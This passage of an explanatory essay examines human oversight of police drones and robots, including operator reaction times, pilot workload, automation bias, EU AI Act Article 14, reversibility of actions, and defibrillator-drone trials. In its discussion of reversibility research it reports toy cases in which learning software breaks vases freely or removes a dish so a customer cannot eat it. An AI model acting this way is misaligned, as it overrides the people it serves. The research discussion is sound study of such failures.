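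5. **Persuade the hearing officer.** In the Ceres Courier's *Six lose illegal fireworks citation appeal*, officers in another California city presented testimony and video in six cases, and all six people lost. They may all have been guilty. In Stanton, a contractor processes the citations and the city keeps 35 percent of the fines, so residents have some reason to doubt the system's neutrality. An argument that the drone flight was an illegal search will probably have to wait for a judge.

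6. **Appeal to the superior court.** State law allows 20 days. A judge hears the case afresh, although the city's file counts as evidence. This is the best chance to challenge the size of the fine. In a case about a short-term rental, a judge cut a $5,000 citation to $750 for a man who represented himself, according to the Coachella Valley Independent's *Excessive Penalties* (2026). For a $1,000 fireworks fine, a lawyer would probably cost more than the homeowner could save.

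## Whether a human can stop a robot in time

A person may have only a few seconds to prevent a collision, whereas a judge can reduce a fine months after a drone flight. Police policies often rely on an operator to step in when a robot makes a mistake. Whether the operator can do so depends on how fast the robot is moving, how many other robots need attention, and whether the operator notices the mistake.

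### Approval, interruption and review

A department can involve a person before, during or after a robot's act, and the timing determines what that person can prevent.

| Type of control | What the person does | What it can prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every act | Confirms each launch, change of target or use of force | Any act the person recognises as wrong | Acts that come too fast or too often to check |
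| Approval of risky acts only | Confirms acts on a list, such as entering a home | Serious acts on the list | Acts missing from the list |
| Power to interrupt | Stops a robot that is already acting | The rest of a slow harm, such as following the wrong man | Harm that happens before the stop takes effect |
| Takeover | Steers the robot by hand | Harm that a simple stop wouldn't prevent, such as drifting towards a road | A broken link, or an operator who needs time to understand the situation |
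| Review afterwards | Examines the record and changes the rules or software | The next mistake of the same kind | The act itself |

These controls differ most when the operator does nothing. A robot that needs approval waits, while one that the operator can only interrupt carries on. Seck builds this distinction into software for institutional decisions, where two of the four levels of review let the work finish and the other two suspend it until a person decides. In the invented car park incident, the drone switched to Person B while Lee, the operator, did nothing. If the switch had needed approval, the drone would have hovered and might have lost Person A for good, but it wouldn't have led officers to an innocent man.

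Requiring human approval only for risky acts is a sensible compromise, as long as those acts are listed in advance. If the robot's software rated the risk of each act instead, a robot that mistook a sleeping man for a bin bag might classify driving over him as harmless and not request approval.

Approval also has stronger and weaker forms. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, adapt a scale for weapons from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

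1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses one.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, but a supervisor can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks with nobody involved after activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally allow only the first two levels, with internationally agreed exceptions such as defences against incoming missiles. Their preference for having operators choose rather than approve makes sense for police drones too. If the screen highlights one of three running men and shows an "approve" button, the operator may not look at the other two, as they would have to when choosing between all three.

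They also argue that people should supervise robots more closely in less predictable surroundings. They compare a surgical robot that mills rigid bone with one that stitches soft tissue, which moves as the patient breathes. By the same reasoning, a patrol robot needs closer supervision in a crowded station than in a locked warehouse.

### How far a drone travels before it stops

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) when its operator sees that it is heading for someone. Assume for illustration that the link delay, the operator's reaction and the command take two seconds in total, and that the drone then brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

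distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

= 15 × 2 + 15² ÷ (2 × 5)

= 30 + 22.5

= 52.5 metres

The drone travels 30 metres before it starts to brake and another 22.5 metres before it stops, taking five seconds in total. It will hit a person 40 metres away even if the operator makes no mistakes.

If a sensor on the drone reacted in a tenth of a second, the drone would stop in 24 metres, less than half the distance an operator would need. Robots should therefore avoid collisions themselves. Flying more slowly also helps, because at half the speed the operator could stop the drone in about 21 metres. Even at one metre per second, a patrol robot stopped by an operator would travel two metres before it began to brake, far enough to knock over a man in a narrow passage.

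The two seconds begin only when the operator notices the problem. If the operator spends 20 seconds looking at another drone, this one flies a further 300 metres.

An act needs approval beforehand if it could cause serious harm before a stop takes effect. This applies to spraying pepper gel, ramming or pinning someone, setting off explosives and breaking a window. It also applies to flying a camera into a home, because the camera will have recorded the room before anyone can call it back. An operator usually has a minute or more to recall a drone after launch, so launches don't need approval on these grounds, though there are other good reasons to require it, such as privacy.

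A robot that follows someone leaves an operator a moderate amount of time to intervene. In the car park, officers stopped Person B 49 seconds after the drone switched to following him. An operator who had noticed the switch could have prevented the stop, so the power to interrupt might be enough if the alert were harder to miss than a message that disappears after four seconds.

Approval for force should also expire quickly. At 50 mph, with the same delay and braking, a drone would need about 95 metres to stop, which is longer than many school corridors. If a pilot approved a ramming attack and a pupil then stepped out of a classroom, the pilot probably couldn't stop the drone in time. Each approval should cover only one target and last only a few seconds, and the drone should abort automatically if anyone else enters its path.

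### One pilot, four drones

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise adequately the "fan-out". They often estimate it with a simple formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it before moving on. If a drone can work unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. The operator spends 20 seconds on the first drone, then 20 on each of the other three, and returns just as the first needs attention again.

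This schedule leaves the operator no spare time. If the operator also needs ten seconds to work out what is happening each time, the interaction time rises to 30 seconds and the fan-out falls to three. Talking to officers on the radio would reduce the fan-out further.

The formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If all four have an emergency together, the last one waits a minute, during which it could travel 900 metres at 15 metres per second. If emergencies were independent, and each drone had one an hour that took 20 seconds to fix, about one emergency in 30 would overlap with another. But a gust of wind or a network failure can affect every drone in a city at once, and the formula is least reliable when that happens.

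Evidence from shipping suggests that the formula may overstate how many machines one person can supervise. Under one proposal, a remote operator would supervise six crewless ships in quiet waters, spending ten minutes an hour on each, which is exactly what the formula allows. Yet *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) finds that current control screens are poorly suited to monitoring even one such ship.

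American police are moving to one pilot for several drones. In September 2025 the FAA allowed a Las Vegas police pilot to oversee up to four Skydio drones at once. By March 2026, 12 more police and sheriff's departments had similar permission through a new, faster process, according to *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* by Player and Stoltz, who both work for Skydio. Long-distance waivers had previously required one pilot per drone, which made large fleets expensive (DroneXL, 2026). Skydio's Adam Bry was still arguing against that requirement at a conference Police1 covered in August.

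The FAA asks applicants how one pilot can supervise several drones without making flights less safe. Skydio answers that the drones navigate themselves and that the pilot becomes more of an organiser. One screen shows live video from every drone. The pilot can take manual control of any drone with a click, or order them all to pause, descend or return.

The group command works well when a helicopter is flying low, because every drone needs the same instruction, but poorly when one drone is following the wrong man and another is approaching a crane. The pilot could pause all four drones, but that might interrupt one that is watching a man with a knife.

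Charlton's *Multi-Drone Operations* reports that by February 2026 Skydio's systems had automatically kept drones apart more than 4,500 times, with no reported failures. If the count is complete, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,500. This is decent evidence that pilots rarely need to prevent collisions between their own drones, but not that they notice a wrong target. Neither Skydio article gives figures for how quickly a pilot with four drones spots a problem. The waivers' conditions might help to answer this, but DroneXL notes that the announcement didn't include them.

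Charlton concedes that "the model breaks" if extra drones add work faster than the software removes it. She also describes several uses that demand very different things of a pilot. The pilot still has only one incident to understand when a fresh drone replaces one with a low battery, but has two when a second drone goes to another call. A cautious department could allow battery replacements now and wait for evidence before letting one pilot cover two calls.

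### Do supervisors notice mistakes?

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how well people keep track of several drones. In two online studies, a total of 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours and tried to name the colour of the one that disappeared partway through. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when eight were added and improved when eight were removed. Participants described large increases as stressful or panic-inducing.

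The participants weren't trained pilots, and a real drone would usually report its own failure. The groups ranged from four to 24 drones, so most were larger than the waivers allow. The study is still a reason to give pilots extra drones gradually. Hunt and colleagues note that no single fan-out figure suits every task.

Studies closer to police work have mostly asked staff how they feel about the technology. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses video from several patrol robots and flags possible incidents. Nine public safety professionals said that it reduced their manual work and that its explanations made them more confident, but they worried about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such tools can let one operator supervise several robots effectively. Interviews with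 nine people are weak evidence for that, because a confident operator may still miss incidents.

The drone triage system in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) has the same problem. In a simulation, participants rated their workload lower with AI support and reported high trust in the system. High trust makes the system's mistakes harder to catch.

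Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In drone software, rejecting a recommended target should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it.

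Automation bias may be weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that did find it under those conditions found much less of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point were better than a similar sample of the public at judging when to trust AI advice. The cadets may have differed from the public in ways other than training, so the result doesn't prove that training made them better.

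Even experts can miss a hazard if they are looking at the wrong thing. In the collision near Toronto, the officer who should have been watching the police drone was watching its video on a television. Trained pilots also have trouble staying alert for hours when little is happening on their screens.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers rely too much on human oversight. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty or controversial system look safe enough to adopt. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes a practical reason for the failure: overseers are often "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review.

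This could happen with police drones. A department might buy tracking software that often confuses people in similar clothes. When residents complain, the chief replies that a pilot supervises every flight. The pilot is watching four drones and catches few of the errors, but the department keeps the software, and the pilot may get the blame.

Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to show that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public would then review the agency's justification. For a drone programme, the evidence could be a test of how many tracking errors its pilots catch.

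Those who defend human oversight reply that it often fails because organisations set it up badly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have responsibility but no real power to prevent harm. They write that better oversight requires people who get the right information, can notice and interpret it, have the skill, authority and willingness to act, and can intervene in time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training should include cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and that overriding it shouldn't harm anyone's career.

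These conditions are sensible, but they come from a framework, not from a trial showing that they reduce injuries. Adding overseers can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring software with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. If two officers must both approve a robot's use of force, each might assume that the other has checked.

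Green's objection is stronger for some robot errors than for others. Much of the evidence about failed oversight concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and nobody can see at the time that a prediction is wrong. People have a reasonable chance of catching visible physical dangers, such as a crane that a pilot can see, if there is enough time. They have much less chance of catching a bad match score unless the screen shows both men side by side.

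Workload limits and training would help in both cases. But CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the FAA's proposed Part 108 would shift responsibility for training to the organisation that flies the drones. A police department would then decide how much training its own staff need, even when it is in a hurry to expand.

### What a robot does when nobody answers

If the link fails, the operator can't intervene, and the robot depends on its fallback behaviour. Skydio's drones fly back and land if they lose their connection or their battery runs low. They use designated safe landing zones if they can't get back into the dock, and release a parachute if they lose control.

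These are reasonable defaults, but each can go wrong. The police drone in Poole couldn't make progress against the wind, so a return command didn't save it. The drone near Henley had no stored home position. Hovering gives the operator time to reconnect but drains the battery, which may run out while the drone is over a motorway. Landing immediately is dangerous in a crowd. A parachute slows the fall but lets the wind carry the drone sideways.

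Ground robots have the same problem. Stopping is usually the safest choice, but a 400-pound robot that stops in a doorway during a fire could trap people inside.

A robot's fallback therefore has to depend on where it is and what it is doing. A drone carrying a defibrillator should probably land near the patient if it loses its link, because returning home would take the defibrillator away from them. A camera drone on a routine call should return home. Planners can settle many of these cases before a flight by marking roads, schools and safe landing places on the drone's map, but they can't foresee every case.

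On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and followed its default for such crashes, which is to pull over and clear the road. That default is usually sensible, but the woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

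At 7 mph, a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds. Even counting the time it took to accelerate, a remote supervisor would have had only a few seconds to notice the woman, understand the danger and send a command. Requiring a person's permission to move after any collision could have prevented the dragging, because the car would have stayed where it was while someone checked the cameras.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to crashes. An equivalent rule for police robots would require a robot to stay still, call for help and wait for a human command after unexpected contact with a person. The rule needs exceptions because a robot that stops on top of someone may be crushing them. Firefighters had to free the woman from under the Cruise car. The robot should at least release any grip and cut the force from its motors, and rescuers need a way to move it by hand.

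### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its strength should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

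- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national lawmakers can exempt police if they consider this disproportionate.

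Once these duties apply in December 2027, a dispatcher using software that sends drones to emergency calls would have to be able to reject a recommended launch or halt the system. But Article 14 doesn't generally require human approval before the system acts, so a city could still let the software launch drones by itself. It also sets no maximum response time. A stop button that took ten seconds to work might comply with its wording, although a regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective.

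The duty concerning automation bias is fairly weak. A provider could try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual, which would do little to help a tired pilot. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into more demanding questions for hiring software, including how the design lets a person override the system in time after an alert and how the system logs each override. A police force could ask a drone supplier the same questions.

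Designers must decide what counts as "in a safe state", which is the difficult part. Dispatch software may halt safely if a person takes over the calls, but how a drone in the air can halt safely depends on what is below it. Article 14 probably won't apply to software that follows people without biometrics, although a quick stop matters most while a drone is following someone.

### Specifying an override system

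A city that wants a dependable override will have to write most of the requirements into its purchase contract and its own rules.

The stop command needs its own route to the robot. If it travels over the same mobile network and through the same planning software as ordinary commands, one fault can block both. A ground robot could have a second radio that cuts power to its wheels, and a large button that a bystander can press. Some people will press it as a joke, but that is a minor drawback. A drone would fall if its motors lost power, so its second radio should instruct a simple, separate controller to hover and then land at a permitted place. The drone must also verify who sent the command, because otherwise anyone with a transmitter could ground it. The software layer that Qin and colleagues tested in simulation could pause a robot automatically, but it shouldn't be the only way to do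 so.

The contract should set a response time and distance that the city can test. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second might have to stop within 20 metres of the operator pressing the button, in at least 99 of 100 tests. With the braking in the earlier example, that leaves one second for the command to arrive and take effect. The tests should include places with poor reception and times when the network is busy.

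Each mission needs a named person with authority over the robot, and that person should never need permission to stop it. Restarting it after a dangerous incident should require a supervisor. Departments should not judge pilots mainly by how many calls they cover, because a pilot who expects criticism for every unnecessary stop will hesitate to stop the robot. The event record should give the reason for each stop so that supervisors can look for patterns, such as a street where the software repeatedly follows the wrong car.

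The rules also need to cover two emergencies that happen at the same time. One option is to keep a second pilot on call and pause the other drones automatically when the first pilot takes manual control. Drones should pause only where hovering is safe, and the second pilot should take over any drone that needs immediate control.

Finally, departments need drills that include deliberate problems. Charlton says simulations let teams practise flying several drones before they do it for real. Without warning the pilot, a trainer could use the same simulations to switch the drone to the wrong target, cut its link or create two problems at once. The trainer would then record how many the pilot caught and how long each response took.

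A few drills are weak evidence of how often a pilot misses mistakes. A pilot who catches all 20 planted mistakes might still miss up to about 14 percent in the long run. If a department's pilots together caught all 300 of 300, their average miss rate would probably be below one percent. The department could also use the results to set the number of drones per pilot. If pilots catch nearly every mistake with two drones but miss many with four, the department should keep the limit at two, even if its waiver allows more.

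## Which physical actions can be undone

A pilot who catches a mistake and stops the drone may still be too late to undo the effects. In the invented car park incident, Lee halted the drone 20 seconds after officers had stopped Person B. Halting it didn't give Person B back the time he lost or remove him from police files.

Undoing an action can mean stopping it midway, restoring the physical state or cancelling the legal consequences, and many actions can be undone in only one of these senses. A pilot can recall a drone on its way to an address, and a judge can cancel a fine completely, but nobody can undo an injury such as a broken hip.

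*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever made the change must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi wrote the conditions for AI systems that edit files and databases, and tested them only on software. Physical acts around people rarely meet these conditions. If a robot injures a man's knee, no record describes the knee well enough to rebuild it, the robot can't operate on it, and passers-by may have watched the police question him.

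When nobody can restore the earlier state, people can only compensate for the harm. Waghmare and Sufi add that knowing whether an act is reversible doesn't replace judging how serious it is. A scratch on a wall may be permanent but trivial, and being trapped behind a robot for an hour may be terrifying even if it leaves no mark.

### Grading what robots do

| Act | Stopping it midway | Restoring the physical state | Cancelling legal consequences |
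|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Easy | Nothing physical to restore, but viewers can't unsee what they saw | Possible if police can find every copy of the video |
| Speaking | Easy, though people may already have obeyed | Usually possible with a correction | Police can withdraw an order and any charge for ignoring it |
| Following | Easy if someone notices the mistake | Usually possible, unless the person got hurt while fleeing | Police can release the person and correct the records |
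| Blocking a path | Easy if the robot can still move | Usually possible, but not if the person was escaping a fire | A court can rule the detention unlawful |
| Touching | Often too late | A nudge leaves no trace, but a fall may do lasting damage | Prosecutors can drop a charge of resisting |
| Releasing an irritant | The robot can stop spraying but can't recall the gas | Most people recover, but someone with asthma may not | Dropping a charge doesn't treat the injury |
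| Striking | Almost never possible | Bruises heal, but blindness and death are permanent | Dropping a charge doesn't treat the injury |

These grades are rough, and people will disagree about them. Even software is hard to grade. Sufi rated 148 software tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and only 75 of the ratings matched the grades in the pair's own draft list. A city that grades its robots' acts should publish its reasons so that residents can dispute them.

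Whether harm can be undone may depend more on the setting than on the robot's action. Suppose Person B had noticed the drone, panicked and run across a busy road. The drone carries no weapon and never came within 20 metres of him, but if a car hits him, the result may be as permanent as a gunshot wound. Stopping the drone at that point would not help. A robot that follows people should therefore back off near motorways, railways and deep water unless an operator decides that losing the person would be more dangerous. Officers who chase someone on foot or by car create the same risk. A drone high overhead may well create less, which is a reason to fly high, but height doesn't help if the person can hear the drone and thinks it is after him.

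### When a robot should wait for a person

Waiting for human approval prevents some mistakes but also delays help. A simple rule can compare the two. Let p be the chance that the emergency is real, D the harm of waiting for a person, and W the harm of acting wrongly. If the robot waits, the delay does harm only when the emergency is real, so the expected harm is pD. If the robot acts at once, it does harm only when there is no emergency, so the expected harm is (1 − p)W. Acting at once is better when

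pD > (1 − p)W

Suppose the probability that an action is needed is p = 0.9 and the harm from delaying a needed action is D = 1, so the expected harm of waiting is 0.9. If a wrongful blow is 20 times as bad as the delay, the expected harm of striking at once is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the robot should wait. If leaving an unneeded defibrillator on someone's lawn is a hundredth as bad as the delay, the expected harm of sending the drone at once is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the drone should go.

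The same rule sets the confidence a robot needs before it acts at W ÷ (W + D). This is about 95 percent for the blow and about 1 percent for the defibrillator. Sending a drone with a defibrillator would therefore still be worthwhile if 98 of every 100 alarms were false.

The decision to send a defibrillator drone is also easier to get right, because it only requires the correct address. For a decision to use force, p must be the probability that this particular person is the attacker and that force is necessary. The detector in the car park reported gunfire with 91 percent confidence, but that was no evidence that Person B had fired a gun.

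The rule assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If reviewers catch only a share c of the wrongful acts, waiting prevents less harm, and the right-hand side shrinks to c(1 − p)W. For the blow, the rule then favors acting at once when c is below 0.45. Careless supervision still does not justify letting robots strike people without approval, because the rule compares only acting now and asking first. A department with careless supervisors can also choose not to arm the robot.

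Some harms are also hard to weigh this way. Nobody can say whether blinding a bystander is 20 or 20,000 times as bad as a short delay, yet the result depends on that number, W. A department that wants its robots to act sooner can choose a low W. And a bystander who loses an eye may gain nothing from the faster response, even if the rule gives good results on average. Legislators should use the rule for acts that are unlikely to do serious harm, such as delivering medical supplies, and decide by law which acts always need a person.

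### Defibrillator drones in Sweden

Cardiac arrest is the clearest case in which delay leads to deaths. About 90 percent of people who have one outside hospital die, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent for each minute without treatment. A bystander can use an automated defibrillator, which gives spoken instructions, but one is rarely nearby.

For *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival*, Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2023) stationed five drones in areas of western Sweden with about 200,000 residents. From April 2021 to May 2022, whenever the emergency centre marked a call as a suspected cardiac arrest, the system automatically alerted a drone pilot, and ambulances went as usual. The drone flew itself to the address while the pilot watched. The pilot then chose a spot on the ground and lowered the defibrillator from 30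 metres.

The 211 alerts led to 72 flights and 58 deliveries. Bad weather, closed airspace and cancelled alerts accounted for most of the missed flights. Of the 55 cases with arrival times for both the drone and the ambulance, the drone arrived first in 37, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds.

Ambulance crews treated cardiac arrests in only 68 of the 211 alerts (32 percent). The waiting rule still favours sending the drone because a wasted flight does so little harm. The emergency centre also easily reversed 11 mistaken missions by calling them off after take-off. Schierbeck and colleagues recorded no adverse events, but with only 72 flights the true rate could still be as high as about 4 percent.

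The time saved seldom led to earlier treatment. The drone arrived first in 37 cases, 18 of which were cardiac arrests that crews treated. Bystanders attached the defibrillator in six of those 18 cases. It delivered a shock in two, and one of those two patients was alive 30 days later.

The researchers then studied the phone calls in *Dispatcher referral of bystanders to retrieve drone-delivered automated external defibrillators* (Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues, 2026), which covers 123 deliveries that beat the ambulance between 2020 and 2023, a period that includes the earlier study. In June 2022 the emergency centre began training staff to tell callers to fetch the device. Among patients who received CPR from a bystander, the share with the defibrillator attached rose from 6 of 22 before the training to 20 of 40 after it. The training was cheap and probably helped, though something else,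 such as publicity about the drones, may also have changed at the same time. Only four patients received a shock, two before the training and two after. As Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care*, researchers have yet to show that the drones improve survival.

Drones may arrive only shortly before ambulances. Schierbeck (2022) describes a rescue in which a drone delivered a defibrillator 67 seconds before the first ambulance staff arrived. Waiting a minute for a supervisor to approve the launch would have removed almost all of that lead. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* describes a trial in Aalborg, Denmark, where the ambulances were faster. All 16 eligible drone deliveries succeeded, but the drones took a median of 4 minutes 47 seconds, compared with 3 minutes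 25 seconds for the ambulances.

None of this research tested a drone that acts without people. In the 2023 study, the median time from dispatch to take-off was 80 seconds, and air traffic controllers had to approve each flight by voice. The results support automating alerts and flight. They also suggest that clearing the airspace in advance could save more time than removing the pilot.

### Can a robot tell what it can undo?

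If a robot could recognise an irreversible step before taking it, it could stop and ask. Most attempts to build this ability use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error.

One approach measures reachability, or how easily the software can return to an earlier state. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes a 2017 method in which a second program learns to return everything to the starting state. If its estimated chance of success is low, the last step was probably irreversible.

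Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found two faults in simple methods of penalizing software for changes that can't be undone. The software receives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so after breaking one, it has no reason to avoid breaking more. It also has an incentive to stop people from changing anything. In a toy sushi restaurant, the software took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. A patrol robot with this fault might try to keep passengers from boarding their train.

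To fix the second fault, Krakovna and colleagues compare the current state with what would have happened if the software had skipped its latest action. To fix the first, they count how much each action puts out of reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Here R is how easily the software can reach state s. In a toy world with 100 states, suppose that pushing a box into a corner makes 40 of them unreachable, and pushing it aside makes 5 unreachable. The penalties are 0.40 and 0.05, whereas the older measure gives 1 for both. The combination avoided both faults in small grid worlds. But the average counts every state equally, so the penalty for losing the states in which a bystander is alive could be no larger than the penalty for losing those in which a box is out of its corner. Engineers could add weights, but they would then again have to decide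 how bad each harm is.

Another approach, from *There Is No Turning Back* by Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, is to train software to guess which of two events came first. A change is probably irreversible if the events always happen in the same order, as with a vase that is whole before it is broken, and probably reversible if the order looks random.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that this method depends on what the software happened to do in training and never undoes a bad step. Their software counts how often it gets back to an earlier state within a set number of steps. When an action turns out much worse than expected, the software also moves back one step. In a simple game with a cliff, this reduced falls off the cliff by more than 99.8 percent. But it worked by putting the player back where it had been, which is possible only in a simulation, so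 a robot that has knocked a man off a platform can't use it.

Software can also learn when to ask for help. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a person labels which states are irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first irreversible state in a sequence of 1,000 with about ten labels, by repeatedly halving the sequence. On difficult simulated tasks, the software needed only around 100 interventions in 3 million training steps. An intervention in a laboratory may only involve picking an object up off the floor, but one around people could involve calling an ambulance.

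Newer work uses physical robots. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm one program that predicts failures a few steps ahead and another that steers away from them. The arm pushed an object that it had to treat as fragile, avoided a moving decorative flower and kicked a ball. Over 50 practice runs of each task, failures that needed human help fell by an average of 73.1 percent. Li and colleagues taught the arm what failure looks like by deliberately steering it into failures. Researchers could not do this with pedestrians, though crash-test dummies might be a partial substitute.

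Other recent studies show that robots are still far from judging for themselves whether an action can be undone. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose grip slips while it unscrews the cap of a vial. Moving the arm back doesn't screw the cap on again, so the robot has to find out what state the vial is in. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes robot software that failed to grasp a bowl and kept moving its empty gripper towards the plate. The recovery method in *RESETTLE* (2026) can correct some failed grasps but doesn't check whether recovery is possible. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found no test that scored how physical robots handle actions that can't be undone.

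For now, people should grade a robot's actions in advance. Waghmare and Sufi's software puts any action it doesn't recognise in the strictest class, and police robots should do the same. A learned estimate could be a useful extra check, as long as it can only make a grade stricter.

### Rules based on the grades

A robot should start with the mildest act that is likely to work. If a man is on a closed station platform, a patrol robot can speak to him, turn on a light and call an officer before anyone considers blocking his way. A robot shouldn't try a mild act that is unlikely to work, such as spending 30 seconds on polite warnings while a fire spreads.

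Acts that are harmless for a moment can become harmful if they continue, so they need time limits. Permission to follow someone might expire after two minutes unless the operator looks at the current picture and renews the permission. That limit alone wouldn't have helped Person B, because officers stopped him 79 seconds after Lee selected Person A. Permission should also expire whenever the software loses its target.

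A human should have to approve any act above a set grade. This requirement could apply to any deliberate contact with a person, which would cover the last three rows of the table. It should also apply to blocking someone's path, unless the robot is keeping them away from a hazard. The Policing Project's rule on contact makes the same exception.

If a robot hurts someone, the department owes that person medical aid. The robot should call for an ambulance, send its location, keep recording and stay out of the crew's way. Its operator shouldn't move on to another mission until a person has taken over. Few robots can treat an injury, so police shouldn't use a robot to release an irritant unless people who can give first aid are already nearby.

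The department should also correct every record that came from the mistake. Stopping Person B might have produced an incident report, a name check, a labelled video clip and an alert to a neighbouring force. If a clerk corrects only the report, the next officer who searches Person B's name may still find the alert. Each record should include the number of the drone event that led to it, so that one search finds them all. The department can then delete or correct them and notify everyone who received a copy. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive already requires police to notify recipients when they correct or erase personal data.

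Restoring the whole database from a backup would be quicker but would cause new errors. When Waghmare and Sufi restored earlier copies of files in their experiments, they erased later legitimate changes. The drone's event record should stay as it is, with a note that the software followed the wrong man, because Person B may need the record as evidence. If the manufacturer uses police footage to train its tracking software, it should remove or relabel the false match.

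Even a complete correction can't reach the neighbours who saw officers question him. A letter from the police confirming he had done nothing wrong would be a small remedy, but he could show it to an employer.

### Sudden emergencies

These rules allow a drone to take a defibrillator to a suspected cardiac arrest without waiting for approval. They are harder to apply when only physical contact could save someone.

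Imagine that a station robot sees a man stumble near the platform edge with a train three seconds away. The robot can sound an alarm and signal the driver by itself, but a supervisor couldn't approve a grab in time. Suppose one in 100 people who stumble this way would fall and be killed, a death counts as 1,000, and the fright of a needless grab counts as 1. Waiting then has an expected harm of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If one needless grab in 20 pulled somebody under the train, the expected harm of a needless grab, W, would be 51. Grabbing would then have an expected harm of about 50, so the robot should not grab him. If this happened only once in 1,000 needless grabs, W would be 2 and the expected harm of grabbing would be about 2, so the robot should grab him.

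The harms are easier to compare in a rescue because someone could die whether or not the robot acts. Whether to let it touch people without approval depends mostly on how often its grip goes wrong, which engineers can test with dummies. A legislature could allow such contact only for robots that pass this test, and only for rescue.

A school shooting is the strongest case for letting a machine use force by itself, because people can die during a delay of a few seconds. But D is only the harm of waiting for approval, which is much smaller than the harm of the whole attack. The school drones in Florida already have human pilots, so having the pilot decide whether to ram or spray someone adds perhaps a second or two, and it gives the pilot a chance to notice that the person is a pupil and not the attacker.

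The link to the pilot could also fail during an attack. Under an approval rule, the drone could not then use force, and in some attacks someone might die as a result. It could still sound its siren and flash its lights, which would do far less harm than force if the figure turned out to be a pupil.

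## Who answers in law when a robot causes harm

When nobody can undo the harm a robot has caused, a court can still order compensation, but it must first decide who is liable.

Suppose police in an American city send a drone to a reported burglary. The drone flies itself there while its pilot, Cole, also supervises three others. Without any command from Cole, it descends for a closer view and hits Ana, a neighbour who has come out onto her balcony. A propeller blinds her in one eye. Her treatment, lost earnings and loss of sight add up to $2 million. Suppose also that investigators later establish four facts:

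- A collision warning appeared on Cole's screen four seconds before the impact, but Cole was looking at another drone.
- Captain Reyes had recently raised the limit from two drones per pilot to four.
- The drone's maker had sent out a software update without testing it near glass.
- A separate supplier wrote the update, which often failed to detect people standing in front of windows.

Ana could sue Cole, Reyes, the city, the maker and the supplier, and each of them could blame another.

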